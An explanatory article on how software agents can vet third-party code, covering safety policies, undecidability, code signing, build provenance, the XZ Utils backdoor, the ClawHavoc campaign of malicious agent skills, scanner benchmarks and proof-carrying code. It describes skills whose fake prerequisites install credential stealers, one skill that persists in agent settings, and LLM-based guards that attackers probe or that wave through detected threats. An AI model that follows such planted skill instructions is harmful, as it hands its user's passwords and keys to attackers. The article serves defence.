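# How Software Agents Can Trust Third-Party Code: Proofs, Certificates, Sandboxes and Runtime Monitoring

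## What it means for someone else's code to be safe to run

An autonomous software agent is a program that carries out a task for a person and chooses its own steps. Most current agents use a large language model. The user describes the task in ordinary language, and the model completes it by repeatedly calling tools such as web browsers, compilers and the command line. Strangers wrote much of the code that runs as a result, and the agent's owner has never read it. This code can do damage, since a program that converts invoices can also copy the owner's passwords to another computer. Computer scientists have worked for decades on how a machine can establish that such code is safe to run. Their methods include digital signatures, formal proofs, isolated environments and live monitoring, and all of them depend on what "safe" means and how far anyone can check it.

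The code producer is whoever writes or supplies the code. The code consumer is the agent, or the system that hosts it, which decides whether to run the code and bears the harm if the code misbehaves. The consumer does not trust even an honest producer, because honest programmers make mistakes and a thief who steals a programmer's password can publish code under a respected name.

### How third-party code reaches an agent

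The oldest way to get third-party code is to install a package, a library of code that programmers publish on a public registry such as PyPI (for Python) or npm (for JavaScript). An agent that needs to read PDF files might install a package that does this, and the installer also fetches any other packages that package depends on.

A newer route is the skill, a bundle of written instructions, scripts and files that gives an agent a new ability. The AI company Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and published it as an open standard that December. Its *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes skills as folders that agents can discover and load as needed. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "tool" for a single operation with a fixed interface, such as a web search, and "skill" for a reusable procedure that combines several operations. Anthropic's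 documentation, *Agent Skills*, explains how loading works. At startup, the agent loads only each skill's name and description, about 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. When a request matches the description, the model reads the skill's main instruction file. If the instructions call for a script, the agent runs it from the command line. The model receives only what the script prints, so a script could read every file in a folder and the model might receive only a line such as "Validation passed".

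Tool servers are separate programs that offer operations to an agent, usually over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that dates from November 2024. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that these servers may run on the user's machine with the user's access, and that people typically install them straight from a source repository with no compulsory review. A proposal to tighten the protocol, Model Context Protocol's *MCP client security requirements for local server*, warns that "one-click" installation can execute embedded commands that the user has never seen. An agent may also fetch a script mid-task because a skill or web page directs it to, and whoever controls the web address that day can decide what the script contains.

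A converter has access to passwords because ordinary operating systems attach access rights to user accounts, and a program that the agent starts runs, by default, under the agent's account. The program can therefore open anything the agent can. This is usually the case for skills on a personal computer, where, as Li and colleagues note, bundled scripts run with the user's local privileges. Access varies between hosts, however. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a skill has the same network access as any other program on the machine, while a skill that a developer uploads through Anthropic's programming interface runs in a container, a closed-off environment, with no network access. A claim that a skill is safe therefore means little unless the host is specified.

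The user's consent also does little to narrow the access. Li and colleagues describe a single approval at installation that covers every action the skill may direct in any later session, even if the author changes the skill's contents. In the ClawHavoc campaign, nearly 1,200 malicious skills in a large marketplace exploited this kind of trust. Security engineers have long recommended least privilege instead, the principle that each party should have the minimum access its task requires. To apply it, the consumer must first specify that minimum.

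Researchers first posed this question for agents in the 1990s, when a "mobile agent" was a program that travelled from one computer to another and ran on arrival. In *Safe, Untrusted Agents Using Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula and Lee (1998) proposed that the arriving code carry a proof of its own safety. In that literature "agent" means the untrusted code, but the word now more often refers to the software that receives it.

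### An exact policy for an invoice converter

Suppose an agent keeps the books for a small firm and finds a skill with a script that turns PDF invoices into spreadsheet rows. The owner is willing to run the script if it reads from only one folder, writes only to another, doesn't use the network, and finishes within 60 seconds.

Those terms are clear enough for a conversation but too loose for a machine. Deleting a file might or might not count as writing to it. The input folder might contain a symbolic link, a file that merely points elsewhere, and the link might lead to the owner's passwords. The converter might open no connection itself and start a second program that does. A safety policy is the consumer's exact statement of what the code may and may not do, and it has to settle such cases in advance. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, a textbook chapter, puts at the core of a policy a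 list of the instructions that could violate safety, together with the condition under which each one is harmless. In that form the owner's terms look like this:

| Event | Meaning | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| read(p) | read the file at location p, or list a folder there | p lies inside /invoices/in |
| write(p) | create, change, rename or delete the file at p | p lies inside /invoices/out |
| connect(a) | open a network connection to address a | never |
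| start(q) | start another program q, or send a message to one that is already running | never |
| running(t) | the converter is still running t seconds after its start | t is less than 60 |

The location p is the actual location after the host has followed every link. The clock starts, and the policy begins to apply to events, once the host has loaded the converter and the libraries it uses into memory. Otherwise, the first row would forbid the converter from loading its own code. The policy permits everything else, such as doing arithmetic and using the converter's own memory.

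Now let B be the set of all events that break a condition in the table. Let trace(P, x) be the sequence of events that program P produces on input x, where x stands for everything that reaches the program from outside: the invoices, the time of day, any random numbers. Then the policy is one line:

P is safe if and only if, for every input x, no event in trace(P, x) belongs to B.

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) studies policies of this kind. Its example forbids a program from writing to disk positions 0 to 511, where the computer's startup code is stored.

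Safety is hard to establish because it must hold for every input. An owner who tries the converter on a thousand invoices has seen only a thousand traces. A malicious producer can write the program to misbehave only after a certain date, or only on invoices above a certain sum, so that it passes all thousand tests.

### Safety, liveness and what the owner wants

Computer scientists call policies of this kind safety properties, which require that some bad event never happens. They distinguish them from liveness properties, which require that some good event eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made this informal distinction exact. If a run violates a safety property, there is an identifiable step after which no continuation could satisfy the property. For example, once the converter has opened a connection, nothing it does later can undo that. A liveness property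 has no such step, because every unfinished run still has some continuation that satisfies it. "Every invoice eventually gets a row in the spreadsheet" is a liveness property, since the converter could still add any missing rows, however long it has been running.

The same authors proved that every property of single runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the converter finishes with a correct spreadsheet" combines "it never finishes with an incorrect one" (safety) and "it finishes" (liveness). Adding a time limit can turn a liveness property into a safety property. "The program eventually finishes" is a liveness property, but "the program finishes within 60 seconds" is a safety property, because anyone can see after 60 seconds whether it has failed. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) makes the same observation about access to a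 shared resource, where "nobody waits forever" is not a safety property but "nobody waits longer than a fixed maximum" is.

Some reasonable demands fall outside both classes. Suppose the owner wants the spreadsheet to reveal nothing about the contents of one confidential invoice. Checking this requires comparing runs to see whether changing that invoice would change the spreadsheet. Schneider therefore defines a security policy in general as a condition on the whole set of a program's possible runs, of which a condition on each run separately is a special case. In practice, a consumer often settles for a stricter rule that is easier to state. For example, a ban on all connections stops the converter from sending confidential data over the network, but also blocks harmless traffic.

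A program can satisfy every row of the table and still not do what its owner wants. A converter that stops immediately and writes nothing satisfies them all. So does one that changes two digits of each supplier's bank account number when copying it into the spreadsheet, causing the agent to pay a stranger. The owner could add a clause that the spreadsheet must never be wrong, which would also be a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition. But somebody would then have to define the right spreadsheet for every invoice layout a supplier might invent, which is much of the work of writing the converter.

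It is even harder to specify what the owner wants from an agent than from the converter, because an agent's purpose can change with each request. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts an agent with a phone app, whose developer knows its purpose and can declare fixed permissions when the user installs it. An agent that has to comment on one entry in a project's issue tracker needs permission to write only in that entry's comment box. If the next request is to summarise the entry, the agent needs a different policy, and the change is stated only in an English sentence.

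### Why no checker can decide such a policy for every program

Even with an exact policy, no program can always determine correctly, in a finite time, whether another program is safe. This is true even if the policy's only rule forbids network connections.

The proof uses an older result about the halting problem, which goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. Suppose a program H could always determine whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program would stop when run on its own text. D then loops forever if H outputs "stops" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D is run on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicted. H is wrong in either case, so no such program can exist.

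The argument about connections then takes five steps.

1. Suppose that a perfect checker C exists. For any program Q, it answers "safe" exactly when Q opens no connection on any input.
2. Take any program P and any input x. Write a new program Q that runs P on x, with a harmless imitation in place of any network connection that P itself might open. On the line after that, Q opens a real connection.
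3. If P stops on x, Q reaches its last line and opens the connection. If P runs forever, Q never gets there.
4. Give Q to the checker C. The answer "unsafe" means that P stops on x, and the answer "safe" means that P runs forever.
5. C has therefore solved the halting problem, which no program can do. So C does not exist.

Hamlen and colleagues state the general result that assuring a program never produces some prohibited event is equivalent to solving the halting problem. Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows more broadly that no general procedure can decide any property of the function a program computes, except the trivial ones that all programs have or that none has. No such procedure can therefore decide whether a program converts invoices correctly, however one defines "correctly".

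The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but a particular program can still be shown to be safe. For example, a three-line program that adds two numbers clearly opens no connection. A search that runs a program on more and more inputs for more and more steps will eventually find a forbidden event if the program can produce one. If the program is safe, the search never ends, and at no point can the consumer tell from the search whether a violation is still to come.

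The converter's 60-second limit makes its entire policy decidable in principle, but not in practice. Hamlen and colleagues observe that "terminates within 100 steps" is a decidable policy, because a program can read at most 100 symbols in that time and a checker can simulate it on every input of that length. A processor that executes three billion instructions a second gets through 180 billion in a minute, which is still a finite number, so a checker could in principle simulate every possible 60-second run of the converter. But a single one-kilobyte file can have about 10^2466 different contents, and no computer will ever try them all. The argument does not apply to a tool server, which waits for requests indefinitely and so has no time limit.

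### Ways round the result

A consumer who cannot have a perfect checker can give up one of its properties, and the simplest to give up is accepting every safe program. A checker is sound if it never accepts a program that breaks the policy. The fewer safe programs it rejects, the more precise it is. A checker that rejects everything is sound but useless. A more sensible checker might reject any program that contains an instruction for opening a connection, even if the program could never reach that instruction. It would reject Q from the proof above without having to know whether P stops, so the rejection might be wrong. It would also reject a safe converter whose PDF library includes a download function that the converter never calls. Any sound checker that always gives an answer must reject some safe programs. How many it rejects among the programs people actually write depends on how it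 is engineered, and the theorem doesn't determine that number.

The consumer can also shift the hard part to the producer. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes a scheme in which the consumer publishes its safety policy and the producer ships each program with a formal proof that the program obeys it. The consumer then only has to check the proof. The producer is much better placed to find a proof, having written the code and knowing why it works. Even so, every sound system of logic leaves some safe programs without a proof. If every safe program had one, the consumer could search through all possible proofs and all possible violations in parallel. One of the two searches would always succeed, which would give the consumer a perfect checker, and that is impossible.

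Another approach is to restrict the language the producer may use. If the language has no instruction for opening a connection, and the host offers no other way to open one, the network rule holds for every program written in it. If every loop must have a fixed limit on its repetitions, every program stops. The second step of the argument above then fails, because nobody can write a program in that language that runs an arbitrary P to its end. The consumer gives up expressive power, however. A converter may work with bounded loops, but a tool server that has to wait for requests all day cannot.

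Lastly, the consumer can let the program run and intervene when necessary. It is undecidable whether a program will ever open a connection, but checking whether its next event belongs to B takes only a simple lookup. Hamlen and colleagues describe monitors as intervening when a prohibited event is about to occur. A host can also rewrite the program beforehand to put the checks inside the code itself. Not every policy can be enforced this way, though all five rows of the converter's table can. Run-time checks usually slow the program down, and they detect violations late. A static check examines the code before it runs, so it rejects a bad converter while the output folder is still untouched. A monitor may stop the converter at the thirty-first of forty invoices, and somebody then has to decide what to do with thirty spreadsheet rows from a program that has just tried to contact an unknown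 address.

Each of these methods depends on a trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must function correctly for its guarantee to hold. If the host blocks the converter's connections as they arise, the base includes the processor, the core of the operating system and the code that does the blocking. If the consumer relies on a proof, the base includes the program that checks it. Security engineers try to keep the base small, since each added part is another place for a mistake, but shrinking it has drawbacks. Necula compares his own design with one that keeps the verifier as small as possible. He concedes that his larger verifier makes his design somewhat less trustworthy, but the design puts a smaller burden on the producer and has handled very large programs.

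Agents can add the language model to the trusted computing base. If the owner relies on the model to inspect a skill and decline to run a bad one, the model becomes part of what must work. Christodorescu and colleagues object that a model is probabilistic, so it may respond differently to the same text each time, and that attackers can probe it for inputs that look harmless. An attacker who can submit as many skills as he likes can keep trying until one gets past a guard that refuses 99 per cent of forbidden requests, even though that rate would be respectable in most of machine learning.

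## Signatures, build records and malware scans

Before running code, most consumers check who published it, where the file came from and whether it resembles known malware, but few compare it with an exact policy. These three checks take little effort and work on programs of any size because they don't require reasoning about what the program will do. For the same reason, none of them can establish that a program obeys its owner's policy.

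### What a digital signature proves

A signature scheme consists of three algorithms. The first generates a private key, which the producer keeps secret, and a linked public key, which anyone may have. The second uses the private key to compute a signature, a short string of bytes, from a file. The third takes the public key, the file and the signature, and outputs "valid" or "invalid". In practice the producer signs a hash of the file, a fixed-length fingerprint (often 256 bits) that a public formula computes from the contents. Nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash, so if someone changes a single digit in the invoice converter, the old signature is no longer valid.

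Cryptographers call a signature scheme secure if an attacker who can get signatures on any files they choose still has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a different file. A valid signature is therefore strong evidence that someone who had the private key signed exactly this file.

A valid signature is evidence of little else. It doesn't link the key to a person, so the consumer has to find out whose key it is some other way. A thief with a copy of the key can make valid signatures. An old version with a known flaw keeps its valid signature, so an attacker can serve it in place of the current one. Above all, a signed program can be malicious, because the signing algorithm works on any file.

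Publishing accounts have the same weakness as keys. In early 2026 an attacker stole the npm credentials of a maintainer of Axios, a JavaScript library, and published a malicious version from the genuine account. npm lets a package run a command as soon as it is installed, and the attacker used this feature to fetch a remote-control program for Windows, macOS or Linux (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026, *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*).

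### Sigstore, build records and reproducible builds

Developers often lose private keys or leave them where others can copy them. Sigstore, a free signing service that the Linux Foundation launched in 2021, avoids long-lived keys and ties each signature to an ordinary online account. It works in four steps:

1. The developer's signing tool generates a new pair of keys.
2. The developer logs in to an account at, for example, GitHub or Google, which issues a token confirming the login.
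3. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that links the new public key to the account. The certificate expires after about ten minutes.
4. The tool signs the file, records the signature in a public log and throws the private key away.

A consumer can later check the signature, the account named in the certificate, and the log's evidence that the signing happened within those ten minutes. The log stores its entries in a tree of hashes, so proving that a log of a billion entries contains a particular one takes only about 30 hashes. Developers can search the log for signatures someone else made in their name.

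Sigstore can't distinguish a developer from a thief who has taken over the developer's account, and a stranger can open a new account and sign malware with it. The consumer also has to know which account should have signed the code. An agent that picks a skill because its description fits the task usually doesn't know this.

A signature on a finished program also doesn't show which source code it came from. For that the consumer needs provenance, a verifiable record of who built the program, from which source and by which process. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that began at Google, grades these records:

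| Build level | What it requires | Tampering it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | None |
| 1 | A record of how the producer built the package | None, since the record is easy to forge, though it helps people find mistakes |
| 2 | A hosted build service that creates and signs the record | Changes to the package after the build |
| 3 | A service that also isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing key away from the build's own steps | Interference during the build |

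A level 3 record for the invoice converter would show that a particular service built this file from a particular version of the source. The record would be accurate even if that source copied passwords to another computer. For many skills, a build record would add little because their scripts and instructions ship as source and need no build.

The consumer must also trust the build service, unless the build is reproducible. In a reproducible build, anyone who starts with the same source, tools and instructions gets the same file, bit for bit. Programmers have to remove sources of variation, such as the date that many tools write into their output. Several independent parties can then rebuild the program and compare hashes, and an attacker would have to corrupt all of them to go unnoticed. These comparisons can reveal tampering during the build, but not malicious code in the source or in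 the tools that everyone uses to build it.

### Thompson's compiler and the XZ Utils backdoor

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how a compiler can add malicious code that does not appear in a program's source in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and compilers are usually written in the language they translate, so each version compiles the next. Thompson altered a compiler's source in two ways. Whenever the compiler recognised the Unix login program, it added a secret password. Whenever it recognised the source of a compiler, it added both alterations to the result. He compiled this source once, installed the resulting compiler, and then deleted the alterations from the source. Anyone who later read the source would find nothing wrong, but the installed compiler would add both alterations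 to every compiler it built from that source.

Reproducible builds don't help if every party uses the same corrupted compiler, since they will all get the same corrupted file. In 2005, David A. Wheeler proposed a test that uses a second compiler. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its source, and T an unrelated compiler, and let c(s, K) be the program that compiler K produces from s.

1. Compute B = c(s, T). If A is honest, A and B behave identically because both implement s, although their machine instructions differ.
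2. Compute c(s, B) and c(s, A). Two compilers that behave identically produce identical output from the same source, so these two files should match bit for bit.
3. If A contains Thompson's trap, c(s, A) contains it too and c(s, B) doesn't, so the files differ.

The test requires compilers whose output doesn't vary from run to run, and it misses the trap if T contains the same one. Even a successful test only shows that the compiler matches its source.

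The 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, came from someone the project had chosen to trust. A person using the name Jia Tan contributed useful changes for about two years and gained the right to publish releases. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 then contained the backdoor, which on some systems let whoever held a particular private key run commands through the remote login service. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it while investigating why logins were taking half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached test editions of several Linux distributions.

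The signatures on those releases were valid, because Jia Tan was an authorised maintainer. Most of the backdoor sat in the project's public repository, disguised as test data, but the instructions that activated it appeared only in the release archive. Anyone who rebuilt the archive from the repository and compared the two would have seen the difference. But rebuilding the program from the archive would have reproduced the backdoor exactly. Jia Tan could also have added the missing instructions to the repository, at some risk of another developer reading them, and then every build record would have been correct.

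### ClawHavoc

The attackers behind ClawHavoc needed much less time to publish malicious skills on ClawHub, the public skill marketplace for OpenClaw. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on its user's computer. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub. The Hacker News reported that Koi Security audited 2,857 skills and found that 341, about 12 per cent, were malicious.

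Of these, 335 used the same trick, posing as tools such as cryptocurrency trackers and YouTube downloaders. Their documentation looked professional, but its "Prerequisites" section contained instructions to install something else first. On Windows this was a program that recorded keystrokes, and on a Mac it was a terminal command that installed Atomic Stealer, a data-stealing program that criminals can obtain for $500 to $1,000 a month. The attackers were after passwords, login keys and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. A few skills in the audit worked differently. Some hid a backdoor in otherwise working code, and one sent the agent's credentials to an outside web address.

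Signatures would have done little to prevent this. An attacker with a week-old account could have signed all 341 skills, and each signature would have covered only the skill's own files, not the program that the instructions told people to download. Signing was also still only a proposal when *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) described ClawHub's publication process. OpenClaw's creator responded to the campaign by letting users report skills, and ClawHub now hides a skill by default once more than three people have reported it. This depends on users noticing a problem, and people whose passwords have just been stolen may not notice.

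Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 703 malicious skills that attackers had published for *MalSkillBench*, recovering some deleted ones from old versions of public repositories. Two researchers reviewed each one by hand. A fake prerequisite appeared in 607 of them (86.3 per cent), and two accounts had published 569. Most delivered ordinary malware by a new route, but twelve attacked the agent itself. One of these changed the agent's settings so that every later session fetched and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never opened the skill again.

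### Why the counts differ

Koi later raised its count from 341 to 824 as the marketplace grew. Guo and colleagues trace the higher figure of 1,184 to Antiy CERT, a Chinese security team, which counted the skills that attackers had uploaded. Later counts fell because ClawHub removed skills. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) reports 627 confirmed malicious skills among the 66,157 on ClawHub on 20 April, just under 1 per cent. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable in the registry.

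Auditors also count different things. Guo and colleagues report that the security company Snyk confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills, while Jiang and colleagues cite Snyk's finding that 36.8 per cent of skills had at least one security flaw, though a flaw may be an honest mistake. Duplicates also inflate the totals. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) removed duplicates from the 703 skills in MalSkillBench, leaving only 193, and judged that 148 of those showed clear malicious intent. The 86.3 per cent is therefore a share of uploads, and a few prolific attackers account for much of it.

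These counts don't measure harm, which depends on how many people install a skill. Li and colleagues mention a July 2026 campaign that reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it.

### How scanners decide

Marketplaces now scan skills automatically. The simplest scanners search for patterns, such as a command that downloads a script and runs it immediately, and assign each match a severity. Others statically analyse the code's structure and can check, for example, whether the contents of a password file could end up in a network request. A third kind asks a language model whether the skill's behaviour fits its stated purpose. The model may receive the whole skill in one prompt or work as an agent that opens files, lists suspicious findings and then reviews them.

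Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Some of the scanners used language models, namely Qwen3.6 and GPT-5.4.

| Scanner | How it decides | Malicious skills blocked | Harmless skills blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own engine | Patterns | 7.4% | 0% |
| skillscan-security | Patterns and combinations of patterns | 85.1% | 50.4% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | Patterns and static analysis | 36.1% | 12.0% |
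| Cisco's skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 | The same, plus a model's findings | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | A model working as an agent | 93.0% | 6.3% |
| skill-vetter with GPT-5.4 | A model working as an agent | 94.6% | 30.8% |

The model-based scanners are clearly better overall, and they took between 20 seconds and 5 minutes per skill, at an estimated cost of 0.04 to 55 cents. But even the best result looks weaker in a real marketplace, where most skills are harmless. If skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 had scanned the 66,157 skills counted in April 2026 and made errors at the same rates as in the test, it would have blocked about 583 of the 627 known malicious skills and about 4,100 others. Roughly seven out of every eight blocked skills would have been harmless. The true ratio could be better or worse, because the test included some harmless skills that looked unusually suspicious,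 and nobody knows how many malicious skills the April count missed.

Many of the errors occur because the scanner has no safety policy from the owner. More than a third of the findings behind false alarms concerned access to passwords, settings or other local data, and almost half of these findings described normal use of a service. One scanner blocked a telephone-call skill for sending an access key to the company that had issued it. Whether such an action is theft depends on what the owner has allowed. If the producer supplied a permission manifest declaring what the skill needs, the scanner could at least compare the code with the manifest.

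Models also let malicious skills through after detecting the threat. In 324 of the 412 misses that Yang and colleagues recorded for AI-Infra-Guard, an agent-based scanner from the Chinese company Tencent, the model had detected the threat but then classified it as harmless or irrelevant. Attackers can also evade scanners that judge code by its appearance, because they can change how a program looks without changing what it does. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) found that scanners relying only on known malware signatures or only on a reading of the text missed up to 89 per cent of malicious skills whose threat lay in their instructions or in how their parts interacted. Some newer tools, such as SkillDetonate, therefore run the skill and observe what happens.

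### When scanners disagree

Using several scanners helps only if someone can interpret their disagreements. Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills from 31 May 2026. VirusTotal combines the verdicts of about seventy antivirus engines, which mostly look for known malware. The second scanner searches for dangerous patterns in code and text. NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses a language model to judge whether a skill's instructions give the agent too much authority or conceal what the skill does.

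At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, more than half of the total. Of these, 29,153 (81.9 per cent) were flagged by only one scanner. All three scanners flagged 468, which is 0.69 per cent of all the skills and 1.31 per cent of the flagged ones.

SkillSpector accounts for most of this gap. It flagged nearly half of all skills and was the only scanner to flag 26,527 of them. Koc and colleagues treat its flags as advice about risk, so a flag doesn't mean that SkillSpector found malware. The other two scanners hardly agreed either. Of the 9,073 skills that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only 586.

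The scanners mostly detected different things. ClawHub's final verdict was "malicious" for 206 skills, of which VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. Of the 25,504 skills with the verdict "suspicious", SkillSpector had flagged three quarters and VirusTotal about an eighth. These comparisons can't show which scanner was right, because a language model produced nearly all of the final verdicts. Employees of NVIDIA and the OpenClaw Foundation wrote the study, so they were assessing their own organisations' products.

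Guo and colleagues had human reviewers check the 703 published skills in their collection. VirusTotal caught 87.9 per cent of these but only 21.6 per cent of the full collection, which also includes thousands of skills they generated to cover other kinds of attack. VirusTotal is very good at recognising the malware behind fake prerequisites, the trick most of the published skills use. An agent's owner who chose a scanner for its record against ClawHavoc would have poor protection against a different campaign.

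### Tool servers that nobody can inspect

All these checks assume that the consumer has a file to examine. If a tool server runs on its publisher's computers, the consumer receives only its answers. The publisher may have released the source code, with valid signatures and a clean scan, but the consumer can't tell whether the server is running that code or has changed since the consumer last used it. Hardware attestation, in which a processor signs a report of the code it has loaded, could supply some of the missing evidence.

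Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026 that Ox Security, a vendor of security products, could identify the owner of the source code for only 70 per cent of MCP servers, compared with 93 per cent of npm packages. Ox also found that 67 per cent of the servers ran on infrastructure controlled by their publishers, so nobody else could verify the deployed code. It is unclear from the article whether these percentages cover all the servers or only those Ox had flagged as suspicious, and Ox has a commercial interest in alarming numbers.

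Even a server with a known and honest owner can change hands. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* reports on an earlier Ox study of 15,465 servers, in which more than 2 per cent of the 5,095 internet addresses no longer led anywhere, and some were for sale. Whoever buys one can impersonate the original server, and agents with the old address still in their settings will connect to it.

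## Proof-carrying code step by step

Unlike a signature, proof-carrying code gives the consumer evidence about a program's behaviour, so the consumer doesn't need to know who wrote it. The scheme, which Necula and Lee introduced in 1996, has four steps:

1. The consumer publishes a safety policy in three parts. The verification-condition generator is a program that turns a piece of code into a logical formula. The axioms and proof rules settle what counts as a proof. The precondition describes what the consumer guarantees at the moment it starts the code.
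2. The producer runs the generator on its code, proves the resulting formula, and ships the code and the proof together.
3. The consumer runs its own copy of the generator on the code it received, and checks that the attached proof really proves the formula that comes out.
4. If the check succeeds, the consumer runs the code as often as it likes, with no further checks.

The formula is the code's verification condition. If it is true, the code obeys the policy.

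### From instructions to a formula

Necula and Lee wanted speed as well as safety, so they worked with machine code, the instructions that a processor executes directly. Their processor, the DEC Alpha, has a memory m and registers r0, r1 and so on, each holding a 64-bit number. Below, m[a] means the contents of memory at address a, and + and − mean the processor's arithmetic, in which results wrap around at 2^64.

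Necula and Lee's example policy protects memory. The condition readable(a) is true if the code may read the word at address a, and writable(a) is true if it may also change that word. To define safety precisely, they describe an imaginary machine that behaves like the Alpha except that it tests readable(a) before every load and writable(a) before every store. The machine gets stuck if a test fails, and a program is safe if this never happens. The real Alpha doesn't perform these tests, so the proof must show in advance that they would all succeed.

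For each instruction, the generator computes the condition that must hold just before it for the rest of the run to be safe. It starts at the last instruction and works backwards. In the table, N is the condition before the next instruction, T is the condition before the instruction at label L, and N[x ← e] is N with every x replaced by e.

| Instruction | Effect | Condition before it |
|---|---|---|
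| ADDQ a, b, c | c becomes a + b | N[c ← a + b] |
| LDQ c, n(a) | c becomes m[a + n] | readable(a + n) and N[c ← m[a + n]] |
| STQ a, n(c) | the word at address c + n becomes a | writable(c + n) and N[m ← upd(m, c + n, a)] |
| BEQ a, L | jumps to L if a is 0, otherwise continues | (a = 0 implies T) and (a ≠ 0 implies N) |
| RET | ends the code | Post |

Under the substitution in the first row, for example, if r1 must be a writable address after the instruction "r1 becomes r0 + 8", then r0 + 8 must be a writable address before it. In the store rule, upd(m, p, e) is the memory that results from storing e at address p in m. Post is the postcondition, which is what the consumer can require to be true when the code finishes. In Necula and Lee's examples it is "true", so it adds no requirement.

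A generator for the invoice converter could handle a request to open a file the way this one handles a load, by adding the condition that the file is inside /invoices/in.

If VC0 is the condition before the first instruction and Pre is the precondition, the producer has to prove this formula:

For all initial values of the registers and the memory, Pre implies VC0.

Necula and Lee's safety theorem connects the formula to what the code does. Suppose the formula has a proof and the code starts in a state where Pre is true. Then in every state the imaginary machine reaches, either the code is at a return instruction and Post is true, or the machine can take another step. The machine therefore never gets stuck, so no test fails. The theorem is proved by induction on the steps of a run. Each instruction's condition includes its own test, so if the condition is true when the machine reaches the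 instruction, the test succeeds. The rest of the condition guarantees that the next instruction's condition is also true.

### A program of seven instructions

In Necula and Lee's example, the kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps a table with one entry for each user process. An entry has two words: a tag, and a data word eight bytes after it. A process may read both words of its own entry, but it may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. Processes can install code in the kernel to do this, and the kernel starts that code with the address of the right tag in r0. The precondition is:

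r0 mod 2^64 = r0, and readable(r0), and readable(r0 + 8), and (m[r0] ≠ 0 implies writable(r0 + 8)).

The first part means only that r0 holds a valid 64-bit number. The program below adds one to the data word if the tag allows it. The conditions in the last column follow from the rules, with trivial parts omitted. They are easiest to read from the bottom up.

| No. | Instruction | Purpose | Condition before it |
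|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ADDQ r0, 8, r1 | put the data word's address in r1 | readable(r0 + 8) and readable(r0 + 8 − 8) and (m[r0 + 8 − 8] ≠ 0 implies writable(r0 + 8)) |
| 1 | LDQ r0, 8(r0) | load the data word into r0 | readable(r0 + 8) and readable(r1 − 8) and (m[r1 − 8] ≠ 0 implies writable(r1)) |
| 2 | LDQ r2, −8(r1) | load the tag into r2 | readable(r1 − 8) and (m[r1 − 8] ≠ 0 implies writable(r1)) |
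| 3 | ADDQ r0, 1, r0 | add one to the data | r2 ≠ 0 implies writable(r1) |
| 4 | BEQ r2, L1 | skip the store if the tag is 0 | r2 ≠ 0 implies writable(r1) |
| 5 | STQ r0, 0(r1) | store the new data | writable(r1) |
| 6 | L1: RET | end | true |

The store at instruction 5 is safe only if r1 is writable. The branch before it skips the store when r2 is zero, so the condition becomes that r1 must be writable if r2 is not zero. Instruction 3 changes only r0, which isn't in the condition, so the condition stays the same. Instruction 2 loads the tag into r2, so the condition before it refers to the tag in memory instead of r2. At the top of the program, r0 + 8 replaces r1 in the condition, and the result is VC0.

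The proof is now short. One of the arithmetic rules is that e + 8 − 8 = e whenever e is a valid 64-bit number, and the precondition guarantees that r0 is such a number. So r0 + 8 − 8 equals r0, and each part of VC0 becomes something the precondition already contains. Necula and Lee deliberately wrote the program awkwardly. It uses r0 for two purposes and reaches the tag indirectly, through r1, as a programmer or compiler might do for speed. Their system still found the proof automatically.

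If the producer leaves out the branch, the program writes to the data word regardless of the tag. VC0 then contains writable(r0 + 8) with no "implies" in front of it. The precondition guarantees writable(r0 + 8) only when the tag is not zero, so the formula is false for an entry whose tag is zero, and no sound set of rules can prove it.

### Why tampering fails

Suppose an attacker intercepts the program on its way to the consumer and deletes the branch. The consumer computes the formula from the altered code it receives. The old proof proves a different formula, so the consumer rejects the package. If the attacker alters only the proof, the result is either not a proof or a proof of the wrong formula.

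The attacker could also change both and supply a valid proof for the new code. The consumer would accept this package, but the safety theorem applies to the new code too, so the code obeys the policy no matter who wrote it. The method therefore needs no secret keys. But the consumer must compute the formula itself, because a producer who could choose the formula could choose one that is easy to prove.

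The consumer's check does not detect every change to the program. If the attacker makes instruction 3 add two instead of one, the formula stays the same because no condition depends on the new value of r0. The original proof is still valid, so the consumer runs the altered program. The program is safe under the policy, which has no rule about what number it may store, but it no longer does what its author intended.

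### Checking a proof by checking types

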